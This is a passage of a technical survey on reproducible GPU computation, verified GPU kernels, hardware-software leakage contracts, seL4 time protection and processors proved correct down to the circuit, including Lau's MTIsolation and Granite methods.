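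| Xin and colleagues | Detent, adjusted for the load | 1.04 to 1.17 times as long |

The people who developed the lower-overhead methods measured both their own systems and the alternatives, so independent tests would be useful. Still, reproducible outputs now look practical. They also have commercial value in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another uses them to update the model. Rounding differences between the two programs can destabilize training. Xin and colleagues report an experiment in which training remained stable when the arithmetic matched and collapsed when it did not.

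Reproducible results aren't necessarily correct, and adding in a fixed order on one chip may give different bits from adding in a fixed order on another. *CertiSum* (2026) describes a stricter solution, in which the machine adds exactly and rounds once at the end. Every order and every chip then gives the same result, because an exact sum has only one correctly rounded value. A proof could use this very simple model of addition. But according to Yang and colleagues, existing ways to add exactly take several times as much work.

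### Proofs about GPU programs

Researchers are now proving properties of GPU kernels, partly because language models have started to write them. Many verification tools look for data races, in which two threads access the same memory location without coordinating and at least one of them writes to it. Others prove that a kernel computes the right function.

*ProofWright* (2025) and *KernelArmor* (2026) present systems in which AI agents help write the proofs. Both use VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs. KernelArmor proves that a kernel stays within its own memory and that its threads don't interfere, given the tool's model of CUDA (NVIDIA's programming language) and stated conditions on the kernel's inputs. ProofWright also uses a language model to translate some kernels into a proof assistant's language. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) objects that nobody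 has verified this translation. If the language model makes a mistake, the theorem may be about a program other than the kernel.

The alternative in that paper uses a fixed translation and proves that two programs agree in 32-bit floating point. It treats functions such as exponentials as black boxes, so it can show that both programs call them with the same inputs, but not how accurately a GPU calculates them.

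Other verifiers omit different parts of the hardware:

- *SentryWard* (2026) covers kernels in which some groups of threads fetch data while others calculate. It checks the signals between them but treats memory ordering as a separate problem.
- Kuiper can prove that a kernel gives the right result without data races. *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026) notes that it doesn't fully model barriers, the points where threads wait for one another, so it can't guarantee that a kernel won't get stuck.
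- Volta, an equivalence checker that shares its name with an NVIDIA chip generation, needs to know a kernel's control flow and pattern of memory accesses in advance, according to *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026).

Leaving memory ordering out of a formal model is often reasonable. If threads share data only across working barriers and there are no races, unexpected orderings usually can't affect the result. The omission matters more for kernels whose threads signal each other with flags.

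The Lean formalisation works at the PTX level, so its proof does not depend on the correctness of the compiler that produced the PTX. The proof still assumes that NVIDIA's assembler translates the PTX correctly and that the chip runs the result as the model predicts. AWS makes the same assumptions about its Rust compiler and processor, but there is less documentation for checking them in NVIDIA's case.

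### Which claims depend on these details

Claims about exact outputs depend on nearly all of them. An auditor who wants to confirm that a company ran the model it says it ran could rerun the same prompt and compare the outputs bit for bit. But if honest runs can differ, the auditor has to accept small differences, and the company might be able to hide a small change to the model among them.

A robustness proof with a narrow margin depends on the matrix unit's precision and the library's order of addition. If the margin is wide, an allowance like Murray's can be enough, unless the library leaves out part of a sum.

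Isolation between users depends on the driver, the GPU's page tables and memory keeping its contents. Rowhammer attacks have already undermined the last of these. Isolation also depends on how requests are batched. If other people's requests change the batch size and that changes an answer, noninterference does not hold. A user who sends the same prompt repeatedly might learn how busy the server is, though probably not much else.

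Some useful claims can be proved without a model of the accelerator. Suppose a neural network on a GPU proposes settings for a chemical plant, and a small verified program on a separate, simple processor rejects any setting outside fixed limits. The proof covers every setting the network could propose, including those caused by rounding, a bug in cuBLAS or a flipped bit. Errors in the accelerator can make the proposals useless, but they can't make the program accept a setting outside the limits. The same is true of a proof checker that examines an AI system's mathematical arguments.

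This works only if someone can state what counts as acceptable and the checker is separate from the GPU. If the GPU can write to the checker's memory through DMA, the proof depends on the GPU again.

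## Hardware features and contracts that software proofs can rely on

A small verified program that checks an accelerator's output still runs on a processor, and ordinary processors leak secrets through timing. Researchers have therefore tried changing what the processor guarantees to software. A hardware-software contract is an explicit statement of those guarantees, including what the hardware may reveal through timing. Most of the evidence comes from prototypes that the contracts' proponents built and measured.

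### What ordinary processors could not flush

In *No Security Without Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2018) argue that the ISA is the wrong contract for security, because a processor can implement it correctly and still give the operating system no way to prevent timing leaks. They propose that the operating system must be able to partition or reset any microarchitectural state that programs share. Partitioning gives each program its own part of that state. Resetting returns the state to a fixed condition before the next program runs, so it works only for programs that take turns.

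The tests covered three Intel processors (Sandy Bridge, Haswell and Skylake) and one Arm processor, all released between 2011 and 2015. One program tried to signal to another through state left behind on a shared core, while the operating system used every reset operation the architecture offered to clear that state.

| Component | Flush on Intel | Flush on Arm | Where a leak remained |
|---|---|---|---|
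| First-level data cache | Only together with all other caches | Yes | Nowhere |
| First-level instruction cache | Only together with all other caches | Yes | Sandy Bridge, Haswell, Arm |
| Branch target buffer, which predicts where branches go | None | Yes | Haswell, Skylake |
| Branch history buffer, which helps predict whether a branch is taken | None | Yes | All four |

Flushing all caches took up to 12 milliseconds on the Sandy Bridge machine, too slow to do on every switch. The researchers could not turn off the instruction prefetcher on either architecture.

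Intel's first microcode patch after Spectre closed only some of the remaining leaks. A later version closed all of them, though it still needed the slow cache flush. So Intel could supply much of what was missing, even on chips it had already sold. These processors are old now, but Sison's summary of the seL4 team's current work, *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, still describes modern hardware as lacking at least some of the necessary features.

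### Switching between two programs

Time protection is meant to stop one program's activity from affecting how fast another runs. Ge, Yarom and colleagues built it into an experimental version of seL4 (*Time Protection*, 2019).

Page colouring can isolate programs' data in a large cache before any switch between them. A page's physical address determines which group of cache sets can hold it, and that group is the page's colour. If program A gets only red pages and program B only blue ones, neither can displace the other's data. A cache of size S with w lines per set and pages of size P has S/(wP) colours. With 4 KiB pages, the Haswell's 256 KiB second-level cache, which has eight lines per set, has eight colours. Its 32 KiB first-level data cache has only one, so colouring can't divide it.

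The kernel needs dividing too. When A and B had separate colours but shared one kernel, A could still send B about 395 bits a second through its choice of system calls. The researchers therefore gave each program its own copy of the kernel, in that program's colour.

A switch from A to B then goes as follows:

1. A timer interrupt stops A, and the kernel blocks interrupts from A's devices so that A can't use them to disturb B.
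2. The kernel switches to B's copy of itself and enables B's interrupts.
3. It flushes the first-level caches, the TLB and the branch predictors.
4. It reads the few kilobytes of data that the kernel copies still share, so that this data is in the cache whatever A did.
5. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer interrupt.
6. It lets B run.

The wait in step 5 matters because the flush writes modified data back to memory, which takes longer the more data A modified. Without the wait, B could learn 1.4 bits per switch on an Arm chip just from how late it started.

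With all this in place, Ge and colleagues found no remaining leak between programs taking turns on the Arm chip. On a Haswell machine, a leak of 0.05 bits per attempt remained in the second-level cache. Disabling the data prefetcher cut it to about 0.006, and they suspect the instruction prefetcher causes the rest. Benchmarks that had half the cache and shared the processor with an idle program ran on average 3.4% slower on the Haswell (11% at worst) and 1.1% slower on the Arm chip (7% at worst).

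Programs on different cores can still signal to each other by competing for the memory bus, which current hardware can't partition. The system therefore has to run only one security domain at a time to stop a program from deliberately leaking a secret, a restriction most cloud companies would not accept.

### Why reading data is a poor substitute for flushing

The Haswell processor had no operation that flushed only its first-level caches, so the researchers displaced their contents by loading the kernel's own data and code. Step 4 of the switch also relies on loading data into the cache. Sison reports that the seL4 team found it infeasible to verify this prefetching without an accurate model of every cache's replacement policy, the rule that picks which line to discard.

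Suppose both lines of a two-line cache set hold A's data, and the kernel reads two of its own addresses, K1 and K2, that belong to that set. If the cache always discards the least recently used line, K1 and K2 replace both of A's lines. If it picks at random, K2 replaces K1 half the time, leaving one of A's lines for B to detect. A proof that prefetching clears the cache therefore depends on the replacement policy, which manufacturers often don't publish. If the kernel uses a flush instruction instead, the proof needs only a guarantee that the cache is in a fixed state afterwards. Sison thinks a manufacturer would find the replacement policy much more intrusive to disclose than this guarantee.

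### A flush instruction for RISC-V

CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor core, replaces cache lines pseudo-randomly. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) added an instruction to it, `fence.t`, which resets the core's hidden state and then waits until a set time. They compared three versions of the instruction with filling the cache in software. The table gives results for a first-level data cache that writes every change straight to the next level. The third column gives the highest reading that noise alone would plausibly produce.

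| What happens on a switch | Measured leak (thousandths of a bit) | Highest reading consistent with no leak | Cycles per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,629 | 0.5 | 1,243 |
| Software fills the cache | 1,165 | 0.5 | 40,650 |
| `fence.t` flushes caches, TLBs and branch predictors | 10.7 | 1.6 | 4,073 |
| `fence.t` also flushes secondary parts the researchers identified | 248.4 | 10.0 | 4,067 |
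| `fence.t` resets everything except architectural state | 21.9 | 27.8 | 4,125 |

The more thorough flush did sometimes leak more, as the fourth row shows. Its signal reached different parts of the core in different clock cycles, so information could pass from a part that had not yet been reset into one that had. Whether this leak occurred depended on the hardware's starting state.

In the last version, the designer lists what to keep, such as the program's registers, and the instruction clears the rest. An omission would make programs lose data, which ordinary testing should reveal quickly. For the earlier versions, the designer had to list everything to clear, and any omission might leave a leak that wouldn't disrupt any program.

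This version also passed the leak tests on other components, except for the instruction cache in a second configuration, where the reading was 13.5 against a limit of 13.4. One such result in ten tests is unsurprising with a 95% threshold, but it shows how little a measurement can establish about the absence of a leak.

At 1 GHz and a thousand switches a second, the overhead is about 0.3% of processor time. It rises to 2.1% with a write-back data cache, which has to write out modified data during the flush. Wistoff and colleagues give the added chip area as 0.13% in their introduction and 0.4% in their results. The lower figure matches the size of the `fence.t` controller alone.

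CVA6 executes instructions in order, which makes it much simpler than a desktop processor. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapted the idea to the open-source version of the C910, the out-of-order core whose commercial version has the GhostWrite flaw. They report that their adaptation fully protected the core against timing channels, reduced performance by 1.0% and added negligible hardware.

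Page colouring divides a cache outside the core into a limited number of equal parts, which wastes memory when one program needs more than another. Cheshire, a chip platform built around CVA6, has a last-level cache that the operating system can divide into partitions of different sizes and flush one at a time. Wistoff, Balas and colleagues propose a general interface for partitioning in *ISA Support for Hardware Resource Partitioning in RISC-V*, using the last-level cache as their example. They describe its overhead as low, based on preliminary results. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, a RISC-V task group is considering whether to add `fence.t` to the architecture.

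### The seL4 proof in 2026

With these features, the operating system has the tools to enforce time protection. Someone still has to prove that it uses them correctly. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) presents a method that avoids modelling each cache in detail. The kernel's model keeps a set, TA, of the memory addresses the kernel has touched, and the team aims to prove that

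TA ⊆ the addresses that belong to the current security domain.

If this holds and the hardware partitions and flushes as promised, the kernel's own memory accesses can't carry information between domains. The 2023 result shows that the extended model satisfies a property that includes time protection, provided seL4's existing security proof still holds once the tracking is added.

Adding the tracking has been the hard part. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) explains that many existing seL4 proofs rely on an operation changing nothing, but the new model updates TA in more than 125 places. After the team had repaired some of the resulting failures, over 685 remained, and Sison now describes this approach as the original plan. The C code also accesses addresses that the abstract model leaves out, so a limit proved for the model may not hold for the code. seL4's confidentiality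 proof will not cover timing until this ongoing work is finished.

### Contracts about what a program reveals

Time protection can't help a PIN checker that takes longer to reject a closer guess, because the caller sees the delay in the checker's own reply. Preventing that kind of leak requires knowing which of a program's actions can affect its timing. A leakage contract lists them. Marco Guarnieri and colleagues describe a general form in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020), in which each contract has two parts:

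- An execution model states which instructions count. A sequential model includes only those the program really runs, while a speculative model also includes those that follow a wrongly predicted branch.
- An observer model states what an attacker may learn from each instruction, such as the branch outcome, the memory address or the value loaded.

Together they turn each run into a list of observations, C(p, s), for public input p and secret s. A processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and every starting state of the processor's caches and predictors, any two runs with the same observations look the same to the attacker. The list L used for constant-time code is one such list, for a sequential execution model.

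Take a program that reads a secret key and has a leftover debugging feature, which is switched off:

```
k = key[0];
if (debug)
    y = table[k * 64];
```

Compare a run in which the key is 3 with one in which it is 7. Under three different contracts, the attacker may observe the following:

| Contract | If the key is 3 | If the key is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential; branches and addresses | Reads of `key[0]` and `debug`, branch skipped | The same |
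| Speculative; branches and addresses | Also a read of `table[192]` | Also a read of `table[448]` |
| Sequential; branches, addresses and loaded values | `key[0]` holds 3 | `key[0]` holds 7 |

The key is safe on a processor that satisfies the first contract. The second contract lets the processor guess wrongly at the branch and reveal the key through the address, so the programmer would have to add a barrier after the check to stop speculation. A barrier doesn't help under the third contract, which permits a leak as soon as the program loads the key.

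The third contract is enough to confine untrusted code to its own memory, but not to protect a key that a program has to use. In the Spectre example, no sequential run reads the secret byte, so the byte doesn't appear in the observations and the processor must not reveal it. Some proposed defences prevent speculatively loaded data from affecting anything an attacker can see, which satisfies the third contract but not the first.

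A contract that lets the hardware reveal more is easier for the chip designer to meet but harder for the programmer to use. *Relational Models of Microarchitectures for Formal Security Analyses* (2021) argues that many contracts omit so much detail that engineers struggle to connect them to the circuit description, and proposes contracts closer to the hardware. That connection is still missing for large chips. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026) reports that current verification techniques do not scale to complex commercial processors.

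### Data-independent timing modes

Arm, Intel and the RISC-V organisation have now made one small part of such a contract official by publishing lists of instructions that take the same time whatever values they process. Programmers need this information to keep variable-time arithmetic out of cryptographic code. *Granite* (2026) mentions that OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, shipped code judged secure under a model that ignored such arithmetic.

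| | Arm DIT | Intel DOITM | RISC-V Zkt |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the guarantee applies | When software sets a bit | When software sets a bit | Always, on chips that support Zkt |
| Who can turn it on | Any program | Only the operating system | Nobody needs to |

Zkt is the simplest for proofs because it has no setting to get wrong. It covers multiplication but not division. Arm's version lets a cryptographic library turn the mode on just for its own code, whereas on Intel processors that need the mode, the library depends on the operating system to turn it on. Intel has also warned that the mode may reduce performance more on future processors.

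Data-independent timing modes don't stop branch speculation or hide addresses, and their effect on other mechanisms can vary between chips. GoFetch reports that setting Arm's DIT bit turned off the data memory-dependent prefetcher on Apple's M3 but not on the M1 or M2. A proof can cite the manufacturer's list of covered instructions as its hardware premise, which is better than relying on an informal belief about multiplier timing, but outsiders can't check the list because they have no circuit description.

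### Pointers that the hardware checks

CHERI, developed at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, protects memory but does not address timing. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number, so a program can turn any number into a pointer. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities, each of which holds an address, the bounds of the memory it can be used to access, and a set of permissions. A hidden tag bit marks each capability as genuine.

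Suppose a program has a capability for a 16-byte array. If it tries to read 1,000 bytes past the start, the processor raises a fault. If it overwrites the capability's bytes to widen the bounds, the processor clears the tag, and the result no longer works as a pointer. Programs can derive a narrower capability from one they hold, but not a wider one.

Arm built a prototype processor called Morello with these features. In 2022 Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that its ISA has the property CHERI depends on: whatever instructions code runs, it can't gain access beyond what its initial capabilities allow until it passes control to another domain through an approved route. They used Arm's own specification of the whole instruction set, about 62,000 lines long.

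This could make software proofs much easier. A verified component could share an address space with unverified code, and the proof would need to show only that the component never gives that code a capability to its private memory. But the theorem is about the ISA, so someone would have to prove separately that the circuit implements the ISA correctly. A CHERI processor can also still leak data through its caches.

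### Why mainstream chips lack these features

Performance is a good explanation for why processors lack some of these features, but not for why they lack a flush instruction that would slow them by 1% or 2%, assuming those figures carry over from research cores to commercial ones. Ge and colleagues write that timing channels come from the same mechanisms that make processors fast, and that removing those mechanisms would reduce performance dramatically. They expect a significant slowdown from dividing up a memory bus, and cite an average slowdown of 7% for dividing the last-level cache between cores.

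Manufacturers also guard their designs. Ge and colleagues expected them to resist revealing valuable details, so they asked for a contract that reveals as little as possible. Their own list of test machines shows question marks for the size of each Intel branch target buffer, and they had to rely on reverse engineering to choose a test size. `fence.t` reveals very little about the design, whereas checking a leakage contract against a circuit requires access to the circuit.

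Compatibility is a bigger concern for some proposals than for others. A flush instruction affects only a small part of the operating system. But CHERI doubles the size of pointers on a 64-bit machine, and developers have to recompile programs and change any code that treats a pointer as an ordinary integer. Even small changes to existing chips can go wrong. Intel withdrew its first microcode patch for Spectre because some computers had trouble booting.

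Evidence of weak demand is less direct. Kunz, Stoffel and colleagues write in *Formal Security Verification of Hardware* (2023) that before Spectre, people generally thought timing attacks threatened only a small set of programs, such as encryption software. Large buyers also have alternatives. AWS already avoids running different customers on the same core, so it has less need for a faster way to clean one. Sison hopes that working prototypes will make the value of time protection clear, which suggests that manufacturers still need persuading.

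### Public money

Public funders have paid for much of this research. The British government put £70 million into the programme that produced Morello, the European Research Council supported work on leakage contracts, and the Australian Research Council funded earlier work on the seL4 timing proofs. The current proofs receive money from the Foresight Institute, a private non-profit, and from Germany's Cyberagentur, a state-owned company that commissions cybersecurity research, through EVIT, a programme on verifiable IT.

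The Cyberagentur also commissioned the study by Kunz and colleagues, published in July 2023 as part of a series on trustworthy IT. It examines how far formal methods can verify the security of a chip's register-transfer-level description. In principle, engineers could catch every security bug by checking the whole design against a complete specification. Kunz and colleagues report that many companies would consider this too much work, especially since it must cover the peripherals as well as the processor. Even then, engineers usually write properties for one module at a time and can easily miss faults in how the modules interact.

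Their research agenda includes contributions to open-source hardware, tools that detect timing channels and methods for designing chips with verification in mind from the start. They leave out leaks through power consumption and other physical effects, because formal methods for analogue signals are still at an early stage. The kind of guarantee they want would therefore not have covered Hertzbleed.

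## Processors proved correct down to the circuit

A proof about software normally assumes that the processor implements its ISA. For a few small processors, researchers have replaced that assumption with a machine-checked proof about the circuit. Some of the later proofs cover timing as well as results.

### How the ISA drops out

Let P be a program, M the ISA model, C the register-transfer-level (RTL) description of the circuit, and S the set of acceptable executions. Two proofs then combine:

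- Software proof: Runs(P, M) ⊆ S.
- Hardware proof: Runs(P, C) ⊆ Runs(P, M), for every program P.
- Conclusion: Runs(P, C) ⊆ S.

This is the inference from model to machine again, with the circuit description in place of the physical machine. A circuit description is a mathematical object, so the second line can have a proof. (Whether the manufactured chip matches the description is a separate matter.)

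The model M does not appear in the conclusion, so nobody has to trust it. Suppose the valve controller's processor has 16-bit registers, but M wrongly gives them 32 bits. The software proof still succeeds, but the hardware proof fails because the circuit and M give different results for any sum that overflows 16 bits. If both proofs succeed despite an error in M, that error can't make this program misbehave on this circuit.

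S must describe something at the edge of the circuit, such as the signal on the wire to the valve. If S mentions instructions or registers, a reader needs M to understand it, so M is back in the trusted computing base.

### One instruction in a two-stage pipeline

The ISA describes instructions as executing one at a time, while a pipelined circuit is usually partway through several. The hardware proof therefore needs a rule for matching the circuit's states to the ISA's.

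A simple example is a processor with two stages. The first stage fetches an instruction, reads its registers and puts the values in a latch, a small store between the stages. The second stage does the arithmetic and writes the result. The program is `r3 = r1 + r2` followed by `r4 = r3 + r1`. At the start, r1 holds 5, r2 holds 7 and the other registers hold 0. The matching rule is that if the circuit finished whatever is in the latch, its registers would equal the ISA machine's.

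| After cycle | Circuit's registers | Latch | ISA machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r3 = 0, r4 = 0 | Empty | r3 = 0, r4 = 0 |
| 1 | r3 = 0, r4 = 0 | r3 will be 5 + 7 | Takes one step: r3 = 12, r4 = 0 |
| 2 | r3 = 12, r4 = 0 | Empty | Takes no step |
| 3 | r3 = 12, r4 = 0 | r4 will be 12 + 5 | Takes one step: r3 = 12, r4 = 17 |

In cycle 2 the first stage waits, because the next instruction needs r3 and the second stage is still writing it. If the designer had forgotten the wait, the first stage would have read the old r3, and the latch would have held 0 + 5. Finishing that instruction would give r4 = 5, but the ISA machine has r4 = 17, so the rule would fail and the proof would fail with it.

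The proof shows that the two machines match at the start, and that if they match before a clock cycle they also match after it, whatever the instruction and the register contents. By induction they always match, whatever program they run. Most of the work is finding the extra facts needed to prove the step from one cycle to the next, for instance that the values in the latch are never out of date.

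### From a paper processor to a light bulb

Computational Logic, a company in Texas, completed the first chain of proofs of this kind in 1989. It ran from a small high-level language through an assembly language called Piton to the gates of a microprocessor, the FM8502. The team included Bevier and Young, who had answered Fetzer in the dispute about program verification. Also in 1989, Cohn reported that VIPER, which was already on sale as verified, had no formal proof at gate level. Computational Logic later verified a successor to the FM8502, the FM9001, which LSI Logic manufactured.

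Thirty years later, researchers joined CakeML, a verified compiler for a functional programming language, to a processor called Silver. The proof went down to Verilog, a standard language for describing circuits. They ran the result on an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the user can configure after manufacture. But Silver used an instruction set invented for the purpose.

In 2021 a team that included Adam Chlipala of MIT used an existing instruction set, RISC-V, for a device that takes commands from a network and switches a light bulb. They wrote its program in bedrock2, a small language resembling C, and its processor in Kami, a framework for proving hardware correct. A single theorem covers the application, the device drivers, the compiler and the processor. Only a valid command can switch the bulb, whatever packets arrive, including malicious ones.

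These theorems are about results. Lau points out that Kami has no notion of a clock cycle, so the light-bulb proof can't address timing. The subset argument also doesn't carry confidentiality down to the circuit, and interrupts give a realistic example of why. An ISA usually lets the processor choose the instruction after which it responds to an interrupt. A circuit that responds immediately when a secret bit is 1, and one instruction later when it is 0, obeys the ISA but still reveals the bit.

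### Security modules with nothing extra on the wire

A certificate authority keeps its signing key in a hardware security module, a small separate computer that signs messages on request but has no command for revealing the key. An attacker who takes over the authority's server can then use the key but can't copy it, as long as the module has no bugs or timing leaks. In *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye (2024) proved that several modules have no such bugs or leaks, including one that signs certificates and one that hashes passwords.

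The proofs use a definition called information-preserving refinement, which compares two situations. In one, the attacker controls the wires to the real module and watches them on every clock cycle. In the other, the attacker interacts with an emulator, a program that can call the operations in the specification but can't read the secrets behind them. The module passes if some emulator can put the same signals on the wires in the same cycles.

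Suppose a module releases a backup key to anyone who supplies the right PIN but, like the PIN checker that stops at the first wrong digit, takes longer to reject guesses with more correct leading digits. The specification returns "error" for every wrong guess, so an emulator cannot determine from it which delay to reproduce. No correct emulator can therefore exist, and the module fails verification.

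The definition also covers leaks that the processor doesn't cause. Athalye's examples include a reply padded with leftover memory contents and a compiler that adds a branch to code deliberately written without one. Another is a module that reports that a PIN is wrong before recording the failed attempt, so an attacker who cuts the power between the two steps gets unlimited guesses. The iPhone 5s had a similar bug.

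| System | Processor | What the theorem covers | Still trusted, apart from the specification and proof tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational Logic, 1989 | FM8502, 32-bit, with its own instruction set | Compiled programs give the right results at gate level | The model of the gates |
| CakeML on Silver, 2019 | Silver, 32-bit, no pipeline | Compiled programs produce the specified output | The model of Verilog, the FPGA tools and the board around the processor |
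| Light bulb, 2021 | Pipelined 32-bit RISC-V | Every sequence of inputs and outputs is acceptable | The translation from Kami to a circuit |
| Athalye's modules, 2024 | Ibex and PicoRV32, small RISC-V cores | The wires reveal only what the specification allows, cycle by cycle | The description of how the host uses the wires |

The signing module on Ibex has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of Verilog, and its specification has 40 lines. Ibex and PicoRV32 are open-source cores that other people designed without this proof in mind.

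Each proof covers only one program on one processor. Lau describes the method as collapsing the boundary between hardware and software. The tools symbolically simulate the circuit running the module's own program for millions of cycles. This is easier than proving that the processor would run every program correctly, because the module's program never triggers most of the processor's possible behavior. But it doesn't give other engineers a verified processor they can reuse.

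### MTIsolation: a separate machine for each program

Lau's thesis, finished at MIT in 2026, contains two methods for proving timing properties that hold whatever software runs. One of them, MTIsolation, deals with programs that share hardware but don't trust each other. Its specification describes a world in which each program has its own machine, connected to the outside only through approved channels, and requires the shared hardware to be indistinguishable from that world. Programs in that world can't compete for a cache because they don't share one. The specification doesn't list caches, predictors or known attacks.

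Let C be the shared hardware with two programs on it, and let A and B be separate machines with one program each. The requirement is:

There exist A and B such that, for every behaviour of the outside world, C and the pair (A, B) produce the same outputs in the same cycles.

The specification limits only what information each machine can have, and A has no access to B's secrets. It doesn't constrain how fast the machines are or even require that they compute correctly.

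This requirement affects how the cores share memory. If two cores send requests to a memory with one port and the requests are served in order of arrival, a core can tell from its own delays when the other is busy. No separate machine could reproduce those delays, because they depend on the other core's activity. In Lau's design, the cores take turns on a fixed four-cycle schedule, and a core can't use the other's turn even if the other doesn't need it. Each core's delay therefore depends only on its own requests and the clock. Lau builds machine A by removing or disabling everything in the shared design that serves the other core.

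When one program replaces another on a core, the specification replaces the old machine with a new one and lists what carries over, chiefly the register contents and the program's own memory. The circuit implements this by draining its pipeline and clearing all other state. The result must be equivalent to a new machine but need not be identical to it. For example, an empty queue may still hold old data if nothing can ever read it.

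Lau applied the method to two RISC-V cores with four-stage pipelines, then changed the design twice. The specification stayed at 280 lines throughout.

| Version | Lines of design | Lines of proof | Time to make and prove the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cores | 2,410 | 13,050 | |
| With better branch prediction | 2,750 | 13,050 | About a day |
| With four first-level caches | 2,850 | 17,750 | 3 to 4 weeks |

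The branch predictor needed no new proof, because the method requires only that the predictor be empty when the next program starts, regardless of whether its predictions are right. Proofs about hardware have a reputation for breaking after small changes, so this is probably the most encouraging result in the table. An automatic solver, Z3, checks the facts about single clock cycles, most of them in under a second each. The proof assistant, Rocq, accepts Z3's answers without checking them.

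Lau also discusses a faster way to clear a cache. Each line stores the value of a counter of program switches, and the cache ignores lines with an old value, so adding one to the counter empties the whole cache in a single cycle. However, an eight-bit counter returns to the same value after 256 switches, which makes lines left by an earlier program valid again. An ordinary test might never run long enough to expose this flaw, but the proof would fail. Resetting the cache before the counter overflows fixes the problem but causes an occasional delay. A program can infer from this delay how many switches have taken place, and the specification would have to permit that leak explicitly.

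The verified design still leaks some information. The time taken to clear a core can depend on what the last program did. Lau says that padding it to a fixed length would be easy to specify but perhaps too slow. That may be pessimistic, given the low overhead that Wistoff and colleagues measured for `fence.t`, which also waits for a set time. A program also has to wait if another is using a device it needs, which reveals something about the other program, and programmers must clear their own secrets from the registers before a switch. Lau also acknowledges that a processor that never did anything would pass, because the proof doesn't cover whether results are correct.

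### Granite and the multiplier that skips zeros

A program alone on its own machine can still reveal a key through how long it takes. Constant-time programming prevents this only if the hardware premise holds, so that running time depends on nothing but the public input p and the contract's list of observations, L(p, s). Granite, Lau's other method, proves that premise for a given circuit:

There exists a function T such that, for every public input p and secret s, Timing(p, s) = T(p, L(p, s)).

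The order of the opening phrases matters because T has to be fixed before anyone chooses s. If T could depend on s, every processor would pass, because one could pick a T for each secret that returned whatever timing that secret produced.

Lau introduces the method with a multiplier that takes one cycle if either number is zero and, say, four otherwise. The contract lets an observer learn only whether either number was zero. To show that T exists, the proof runs a second copy of the multiplier on substitute inputs. When the real multiplier gets 6 × 7, the copy receives only the fact that neither number is zero, and it multiplies two non-zero stand-ins. When the real one gets 0 × 9, the copy multiplies 0 × 0. Both multipliers take four cycles in the first case and one in the second. The copy never had the real numbers, so the timing can depend only on whether either of them was zero.

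Now suppose a designer adds a shortcut for multiplying by one. Then 1 × 7 takes one cycle and 6 × 7 takes four, though the contract reveals the same information about both ("no zeros"). No function of that information can give two different cycle counts, so the proof fails until the designer removes the shortcut or adds the leak to the contract.

The multiplier's specification also requires it to return the right products in the right order. While no result is ready, the multiplier's output wires may carry any value, even part of a secret, and the rest of the processor has to ignore them.

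For a whole processor, the second copy is a shadow core that fetches the same instructions as the real core but has dummy data in its memory. When an instruction executes, the shadow core receives the branch outcome, the address or the zero flag from L, because it can't compute them from dummy data. If the two cores stay synchronized on every cycle, T consists of running the shadow core.

Granite proves correct results and absence of leaks together because L describes what the program does according to the ISA, so someone has to show that the circuit executes that program. Earlier work with automatic checkers assumed this, so a careful reader still had to audit the circuit.

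The shadow core also handles Spectre without a special case. An instruction that runs only because of a misprediction never completes, so its address isn't in L and the shadow core has no access to it. If that address affected the real core's timing, the two cores' timing would differ.

### A cipher and its processor in one theorem

Lau proved a four-stage RISC-V core correct down to the circuit, including branch prediction, interrupts, exceptions, and input and output. Adding branch prediction to an earlier version took less than a day. Adding interrupts required changes to the specification and a new account of when an instruction is certain to complete, since an interrupt can cancel instructions that had seemed certain to. A second processor, with three stages and a quite different structure, needed a new main proof but almost no change to the specification.

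To complete the chain, Lau wrote a small program that examines RISC-V machine code, marks every value as public or secret, and rejects the code if a secret reaches a branch, an address or an instruction whose duration varies. Writing this checker and proving it sound took about two days. It accepted an existing C implementation of the Salsa20 cipher, compiled with ordinary tools, in under a second. The resulting theorem is that the timing of the circuit's output signals doesn't depend on the secret data. The compiler doesn't need to be correct, because the checker works on its output.

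The contract is no longer part of the trusted computing base here, as with M earlier. This is useful because a contract can be wrong, as Lau's first one was about interrupt registers. According to *Granite*, earlier work that verified constant-time programs down to RISC-V had the same omission, and nothing at the ISA level would have forced anyone to notice it.

The proof still relies on the proof assistant's kernel, a model of the memory, the description of what an observer sees, and 200 unverified lines of code that print the design as SystemVerilog. Lau found no formal definition of SystemVerilog complete enough to verify those lines against. Design tools accepted the output for an FPGA, but Lau has not tested it on one as part of a complete system.

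The core predicts which instructions to fetch but resolves each branch before any later instruction can reach data memory, so the two-line Spectre attack does not work on it. The core supports only part of RISC-V, runs one stream of instructions and has no verified caches. The theorem covers timing to the clock cycle but not power consumption, and it assumes a single clock. Nobody has yet combined Granite with MTIsolation, so there is no proof that a constant-time program does not leak its secrets on a shared machine.

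### What chipmakers prove

Commercial chip designers also use formal methods, but only on parts of a chip. After the Pentium's division error, Intel and AMD applied them heavily to arithmetic. In 2009, Intel's engineers reported that they had proved the Core i7's whole execution cluster correct and had dropped the usual simulation tests for it. The cluster is the part that carries out every elementary operation. The work took about twenty person-years, and the engineers considered it unusually ambitious even though it covered only one component.

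The usual method is model checking. Engineers write assertions, short statements about how signals should behave over time, and a tool searches the circuit's possible states for a violation. *FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study from NVIDIA and the University of California, Berkeley, describes this as increasingly common alongside simulation, which checks only the states that the chosen inputs reach. It gives the cost of expert labour as the main obstacle to wider use. On average, projects now spend more on verification than on design, and a growing share still find a critical bug after manufacture.

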